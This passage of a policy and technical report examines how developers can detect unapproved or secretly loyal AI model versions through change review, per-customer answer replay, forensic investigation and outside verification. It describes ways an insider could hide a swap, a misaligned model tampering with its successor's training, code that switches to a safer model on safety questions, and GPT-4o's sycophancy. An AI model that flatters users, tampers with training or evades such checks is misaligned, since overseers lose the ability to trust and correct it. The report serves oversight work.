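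Measured behaviour is closer to what a safety reviewer cares about, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose the approved model refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful test requests. The difference between two identical models' scores on this test would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A developer that reviews any version whose score falls by at least two points would needlessly review about 2% of unchanged models and miss about half of the models whose true refusal rate had fallen by two points. With 10,000 requests, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 points. The developer could then lower the threshold to one point, which would flag fewer than one in 1,000 unchanged models and catch nearly every two-point drop.

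The developer should compare each update with a fixed baseline, as in the news agency's monthly test. That baseline should be the last version that had a full review. Otherwise, ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by one point could take it from 95% to 85% without a new review.

Since each threshold misses something different, a developer could use several and hold a review when a change crosses any of them.

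### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in a post on 2 May.

The update combined several changes to the later stages of training, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

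OpenAI reviewed the update by running its standard automated evaluations and safety tests, having experts try the model, and giving it to a small share of users. The automated results looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

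By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when test scores were good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to experts' impressions, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

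A threshold based on compute or dangerous capabilities probably would not have required a review of this update. A rule covering any change to the training rewards would have, but OpenAI did review the update, and that review did not include the right test. The developer therefore also has to decide what to test, based on what the change could plausibly affect. For example, rewarding a model for answers that users like could make it flatter them. When an update combines several changes, the combined version also needs its own tests, even if each change has passed separately.

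### European rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply different rules to a model's original developer and to other companies that modify it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the EU's AI Act on them.

For the original developer, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and anything the developer does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning and quantization, counts as work on the same model. Updates can still need review, because under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models (those "with systemic risk") must keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model exists. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

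Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third compute test as an indication of such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

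The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model substantially, but acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models from the full obligations. Because the test determines legal responsibility for a modified model, a developer should not use it to decide whether a fine-tune is safe.

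The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed rules for models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Each developer that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

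The developer must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and a major change in how products use the model. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model, but it does not have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of training.

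The Code also has a time limit. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify for this last exception, a model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
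- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless gains.
- The developer knows of no difference that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A secretly loyal copy of the reference model could easily meet the benchmark condition. It would also meet the other two if the people filling in the report did not know about the loyalty. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer looked for differences and whether it compared the weights.

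### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can serve as the report.

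The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. A developer can therefore write a lenient rule, but outsiders can read and criticise it, and the developer must not make materially false statements about following it.

Two other definitions limit how much the law would help against an insider. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a developer can modify a model for its own staff and AI agents without publishing a transparency report. The developer must still send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An unauthorised change to a model's weights is in itself a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the developer discovered that someone had served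 M to selected customers for a month, the law might not require it to report this.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording for modified models and also lets the developer decide what counts as "substantially modified". The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will be able to consider further reporting requirements, and it might use them to make the rule on modified models more precise.

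### What the companies' frameworks cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, provides for Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. When Anthropic introduced these reports in version 3.0, in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months and to discuss any significantly more capable model when releasing it.

The company previously used numerical triggers. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required a new comprehensive assessment if tests showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more calculation). It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A small harmful fine-tune could have stayed below both thresholds.

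Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers new frontier models, major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI has to test incremental updates to find out which ones meet the last condition. The framework focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Sycophancy is not among these areas, so OpenAI had no particular reason under the framework to hold back the GPT-4o update nine days later.

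Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. This gives little protection against the executives whom Forethought considers the greatest risk.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements in California and the EU. It is also OpenAI's public summary for the EU Code. California requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so an auditor should look for OpenAI's definition in the framework.

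In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0, from September 2025, instead calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

All three companies have relied mainly on capability gains to decide when to reassess a model. That makes sense for the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon, but a model can become less honest, or loyal to one person, without becoming more capable. The EU Code also covers material changes in a model's "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave.

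### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers want to retrain their software as they collect more data, but they normally have to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

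1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the method and the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might detect 92% of strokes and wrongly flag 8% of healthy scans. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the program on images from new types of scanner and test each version on 2,000 scans never used for training. The new version must do at least as well on both measures and must not get noticeably worse for any age group.

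The manufacturer can release a retrained version without a new application if it detects 94% of strokes, wrongly flags 7% of healthy scans, and performs no worse for any age group. If the version detects 95% of strokes but wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to add tumour detection, because nobody reviewed the program for that purpose.

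An AI developer could write a similar plan for system prompt edits that affect only the length and format of answers. The plan would list the tests in advance and set a limit, such as a one-point drop on any test. Anthropic's 2026 instruction to keep Claude's answers short would have failed the plan's tests only if they had included the wider evaluations that eventually showed a 3% drop.

The approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A stroke detector has one task and a clear measure of success, while no fixed set of tests can cover everything people ask a chatbot. The FDA also approves the plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas an AI developer would usually approve its own. And an insider who can read the plan knows which tests M has to pass. Such plans therefore suit changes to prompts and settings better than changes to weights, where a reviewer should also check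 for differences that nobody predicted.

### Classes of change

The table below combines these rules with the methods for verifying a model. No regulator or company has adopted it as a standard.

| Change | Evidence needed | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Digests match the current approved manifest | Automatic |
| Repeatable conversion | A second team gets the same digest, and the copy passes a shorter set of safety tests | Release committee, once for each derived copy |
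| New prompt or setting | A record of the exact edit, and tests of the whole product within limits set in advance | Two people, one from outside the product team |
| Small fine-tune | Signed records of the data and settings, predicted effects, a comparison with the earlier weights, and safety and behaviour tests | Release committee, after a report from someone outside the training team |
| New training | The same records, plus full evaluations of dangerous capabilities and behaviour, some by outside testers | Full safety review, with an independent reviewer able to block the release |

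Software should assign the class wherever possible, so that an insider cannot choose it. If all the digests match, the change is an exact copy. If only the prompt's digest differs, the change is a new prompt. If the weights have a new digest and a second team cannot reproduce that digest from the approved checkpoint, the developer should treat the change as at least a small fine-tune, however the requester labeled it. If an insider submitted M as a quantized copy, M would fail this conversion check.

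People still have to decide which changes count as small fine-tunes and which count as new training. A reasonable rule would allow the lighter process only for a fine-tune with one narrow, declared purpose. The GPT-4o update changed the rewards and combined several improvements, so it would count as new training even though it probably took little compute compared with pretraining.

Some changes need more scrutiny than their class suggests. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5's classifiers by changing a setting, but this would in effect release Mythos 5 to the public. Any change that removes a safeguard, gives the model new tools or opens it to new users should therefore get a full review, even if the weights stay the same.

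### The case against heavy review

Reviews can delay urgent safety fixes. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and a flaw causes a harmful answer in one of every 10,000. Each day spent reviewing the fix would allow another 10,000 harmful answers, or 100,000 over a ten-day review. When OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy, it changed the prompt within hours. If it had had to finish a full review first, users would have had the sycophantic model for longer.

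Reviewers who approve 50 harmless changes a week may also stop reading them closely, which would make it easier to hide a harmful one. If reviews are slow, developers might combine many changes into a few large releases. This makes the cause of a problem harder to find, as OpenAI discovered when several changes that had each looked beneficial caused trouble together.

These are good reasons to keep the lighter classes quick, but they do not justify exempting all safety fixes, because an insider would call M a safety fix.

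A developer can have an emergency process that permits only a few kinds of change, such as blocking a category of requests, turning off a tool or returning to an earlier approved model. Two people approve each change, which is logged immediately and expires after perhaps 72 hours unless a reviewer confirms it. If the change restores an earlier model, the reviewer should also check why the developer stopped using it. The emergency process should never permit new weights. If a fix requires them, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model while evaluators test the new version.

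## Checking every server and investigating a mismatch

An insider who skips the review process altogether will not file M, the unapproved model, as any class of change. To find it, the developer has to check the servers themselves, starting with a complete list of them. A large developer may serve one model in at least five kinds of place:

| Place | Why a swap could go unnoticed | What to check |
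|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API and apps | Thousands of servers restart and update all the time | The digest at every load, and replays of random answers |
| Cloud partners | The partner's staff control the machines | Proof from the hardware where available, and test requests from ordinary customer accounts |
| Internal tools | Engineers routinely load experimental models | That any model doing real work is an approved one |
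| Isolated government systems | No connection carries logs or alarms out | Signed reports that inspectors collect on site |
| Customer fine-tunes | Each customer's weights differ for good reasons | The digest of the base model, and a separate one for each adapter |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone hiding a violation has to get past only one part of a verification system and will choose the weakest, so the system is about as likely to catch them as its weakest part. A gap in the server list therefore matters even when the other checks are strong. Suppose a developer's checks catch 99% of swaps on listed servers, but nobody looks for unlisted servers. An insider can put M on an unlisted server and route a few chosen requests there, and every listed server will still pass.

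Someone outside the serving team should therefore compare the team's register with purchase and lease records, electricity bills, the network addresses that answer model requests, and the logs of who has copied the weights. If the company has bought 10,000 servers and the register lists 9,940, someone has to find the other 60.

The company's internet gateway can also block traffic from unlisted machines. Rinberg and colleagues assume a stricter rule, that output can leave the data centre only if it belongs to a recorded request.

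### Why internal servers come first

Leaving internal tools until last is risky, even though no customer depends on them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model doing AI research would have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training. A secretly loyal M could do the same, and the next approved checkpoint would then already contain the change.

The developer's own checks matter more for an internal model because outsiders cannot send it test prompts. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that an international agreement could require AI systems to be approved before deployment, even if only the developer will use them.

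Researchers still need to run unapproved checkpoints to study them. A developer can allow this on a separate cluster whose models cannot change production code, training data or the tools that check other models.

### How many answers to replay

Suppose M answers a share f of all requests, and the developer replays n requests chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them came from M is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

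| Share of requests that M answers | Replays needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

The number of replays needed is roughly 3 divided by f. It does not depend on total traffic, so 3,000 replays are as informative for a service with a billion requests a day as for one with a million. By Cankaya's figures, if 10,000 random checks find nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that M answers no more than 0.03% of requests.

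This assumes that a replay detects M whenever M generated the answer. If M behaves so much like the approved model that replay detects only one in ten of its answers, the developer needs ten times as many replays. One suspicious answer may not be convincing evidence. When M answers 1% of requests, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 460 checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of its answers, but the same chance of including at least 100 requires 12,460 checks.

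### A swap aimed at one customer

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, and an insider routes all 1,000 of one customer's requests to M, so M answers one request in a million. The developer would need to replay about 3 million random requests that day to have a 95% chance of including one that M answered, but replaying any one of that customer's requests would be enough.

The developer should therefore sample each customer separately, which makes a targeted swap much harder to hide. With 100,000 business customers, replaying one request from each would take 100,000 replays a day. If the insider had swapped the model for all of one customer's requests, that customer's first replay would include an answer from M. If M answered only a tenth of the customer's requests, the developer would need 29 days for a 95% chance of including one. A very brief swap can still escape. If M answered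 ten of the customer's 1,000 requests on a single day and then disappeared, the developer would have to replay about 260 of that day's requests for the same chance.

M may be on only one server, so each server needs its own sample. Government customers and the company's own research agents should get a larger share of the checks than their share of traffic.

An insider might target a customer who pays for a service that keeps none of their data, because there would be nothing to replay. Baker and colleagues suggest that these customers could keep their own records and supply them on request. Alternatively, the developer could give the checker only hashes of the data, let the checker choose some at random, and keep just the matching records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model on it, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than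 cost.

### False alarms

At a 1% false-positive rate, 10,000 checks a day produce about 100 false alarms. Engineers who have dismissed the first 50 may not look closely at the rest, so they could miss a real mismatch.

A second test on the flagged cases can cut this to about one false alarm a day, if it also has a 1% false-positive rate and its false alarms have different causes from the first test's. Repeating the same replay on the same answer would probably repeat the error, so the checker should instead replay new answers from that server on the same type of GPU, or hash the server's files again. Requiring a server to fail both tests reduces sensitivity somewhat, as in the news agency's monthly test.

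Several alarms together can also be stronger evidence than one. If the developer checks an honest server 200 times in a month, it should cause about two false alarms, and only about one such server in 25,000 would cause ten or more by chance. Rinberg and colleagues point out that defenders do not know in advance whether an attacker will concentrate on one user, one machine or a small part of many conversations, so no single way of combining the scores is always best. The developer should count alarms by server, customer and model version.

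### The order of investigation

Once another test has confirmed an alarm, the developer should stop sending requests to the machine but leave it running. The investigators can then work from the evidence that disappears fastest to the evidence that lasts:

1. **Preserve the machine's state.** Copy the memory, disk, loaded adapters, logs and routing settings, and sign a digest of the copy. If the model runs in an enclave, nobody can copy its memory from outside, so the enclave software needs a way to export it, encrypted for the investigators.
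2. **Hash the files again.** Do this on another machine, since malware on the server could present clean files to anyone who asks.
3. **Compare the settings** with the approved record, including the system prompt, adapters, software versions and routing rules.
4. **Replay the flagged answers** on the approved weights, with the settings and batch sizes that the server recorded.
5. **Compare the weights.** If the files or the copy in memory differ from the approved version, subtract one from the other to see where and how.
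6. **Trace the approval.** Find out who signed the change, who started it, and which accounts and machines they used.

The combination of results narrows down the cause:

| Result | What it points to |
|---|---|
| A few scattered bits differ in the files | A faulty disk or an interrupted copy |
| The files match a different approved model | A wrong setting, or a deliberate return to an older model |
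| The files match no approved model | A swap, or a conversion that nobody recorded |
| The files match but the settings differ | An unapproved prompt, adapter or routing rule |
| Files and settings match but the replay fails | A change in memory, hidden forwarding to another server, or a serving bug |
| Everything matches | A false alarm, or a change that someone reversed in time |

None of these results proves intent. A hurried engineer and a malicious insider could both point a server at the wrong file. The access records may distinguish the two cases, for example if the change came from an account whose owner was asleep, or if someone turned off an alarm just before it. But the name in a log may belong to another victim, since the LiteLLM attacker used other people's tokens.

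Cankaya notes that any verification scheme deters less cheating if cheats know that others will accept "malfunction" as an excuse, but that false alarms will soon destroy the arrangement if the checker treats every fault as cheating. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on steps that end in a finding of either error or malice. A company could apply this internally by letting the serving team close only a fixed number of unexplained alarms as bugs before outside investigators take over.

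### When to return to the approved checkpoint

Taking one server out of use causes little disruption, so the developer should do it at the first confirmed alarm. Reloading the whole fleet is more disruptive, but it makes sense to do so immediately if the files on any production server match no approved model and a disk fault cannot explain the difference, or if several servers show the same unexplained replay failure. The developer should not wait to learn the motive. If the weights and settings match and the only symptom is slightly worse answers, the service can usually continue while engineers look for a bug.

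The replacement servers should load the approved checkpoint from a copy that the suspected account could not access. If that account also helped approve the checkpoint, the checkpoint itself is in doubt, and the developer should go back to an earlier model that other people approved or restrict the service until a new review is complete.

Reloading the approved model does not undo what M has already done. If M was writing code or preparing training data inside the company, someone has to review everything it produced since the last clean check. That may be a day's output if the company checks daily or a month's if it checks monthly, and it includes any model trained during that time.

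### Who runs the checks

Nobody who can deploy a model should also be able to change its reference digest, choose which answers to replay, edit the records or close an alarm. The release committee can sign the digest, but the evaluation team and an outside auditor should each hold a copy. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that every system that uses the list of approved models keep its own record of the digests it has seen and regularly check that those digests are still on the list. An attacker would then have to alter many systems at once.

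They also propose having separate teams of engineers or AI agents run several verification servers in isolated environments. If agents do this work, they should not run on the model they are checking. These servers handle no customer requests, so their code can be slow, simple and easy to review. But they hold a copy of the weights, which makes them a target for theft. Rinberg and colleagues would reduce that risk by letting little more than the verdict leave the server.

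Each alarm should go simultaneously to the security team, the outside auditor and a non-executive board member. A missing report should also count as an alarm, because otherwise an insider could silence the system by unplugging it. The auditor can test this by secretly having an altered model loaded on an isolated server and timing how long the alarm takes to arrive.

Executives may still be able to pressure everyone inside the company. To guard against an operator that suppresses whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building the checker controls, so that someone with something to report does not stand out. This probably works better against a secret training project than against a swap, because more people would be involved in the training. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, while one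 or two people might be enough to replace a file.

### Checks by a party that does not trust the operator

A regulator or a rival government may not believe anything the developer's own systems report. Cankaya's design, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in AI safety, is for that situation:

1. A simple device on the network cable leaving a group of servers hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the checker.
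2. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. The checker later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the traffic behind them.
4. In a sealed area of the operator's data centre, at least three separate computer systems replay the work on the declared model. The operator trusts one of them, the checker another and a third party the last.
5. A result leaves the area only if the systems agree, and it reveals as little as possible.

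If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the replay gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the systems disagree with one another.

The hashes also stop an insider from falsifying the log that a replay relies on, because the device hashes M's answer as it leaves, before anyone knows whether the checker will choose it. A developer could use just this part of the design, with the security team in charge of the device.

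Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the hardware it monitors costs. Much of the system does not exist yet. Nobody has built the device that removes hidden messages from network traffic in the fixed, hard-wired form that such an agreement would probably need. It is also unclear how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic a replay could explain, and how to install and power the equipment securely. Cankaya calls the draft's threat model underdeveloped.

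Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed area. Using zkLLM's speed on a 13-billion-parameter model, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If a day's checks found no violations, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above 0.028%. At the 17 billion daily requests that Cankaya assumes, a rate below that limit could still mean almost 5 million violations a day.

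In a working paper for the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The checker uses the six layers to establish whether the operator's declarations are true, whether the declared activity follows the rules, and whether any computing is missing from the declarations.

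Baker and colleagues consider an operator whose declared code switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Replaying that code would reproduce every answer because the switch is part of it, so the checker would also have to inspect the code or require the operator to reveal intermediate results. They are not sure their proposed tests would be enough.

No one has a complete method for analysing tapped data to show that a group of chips ran only the declared work, and tapping every connection between chips would require new hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, though the layers that rely on people could start sooner. Operators might find it easier to trust a neutral third party as the checker, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

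Their design is also meant for activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. M could serve one customer from a single server, which would be too small for power measurements to detect. A regulator that adopted the design would still need a full list of the developer's servers and a separate sample of answers for each important customer.
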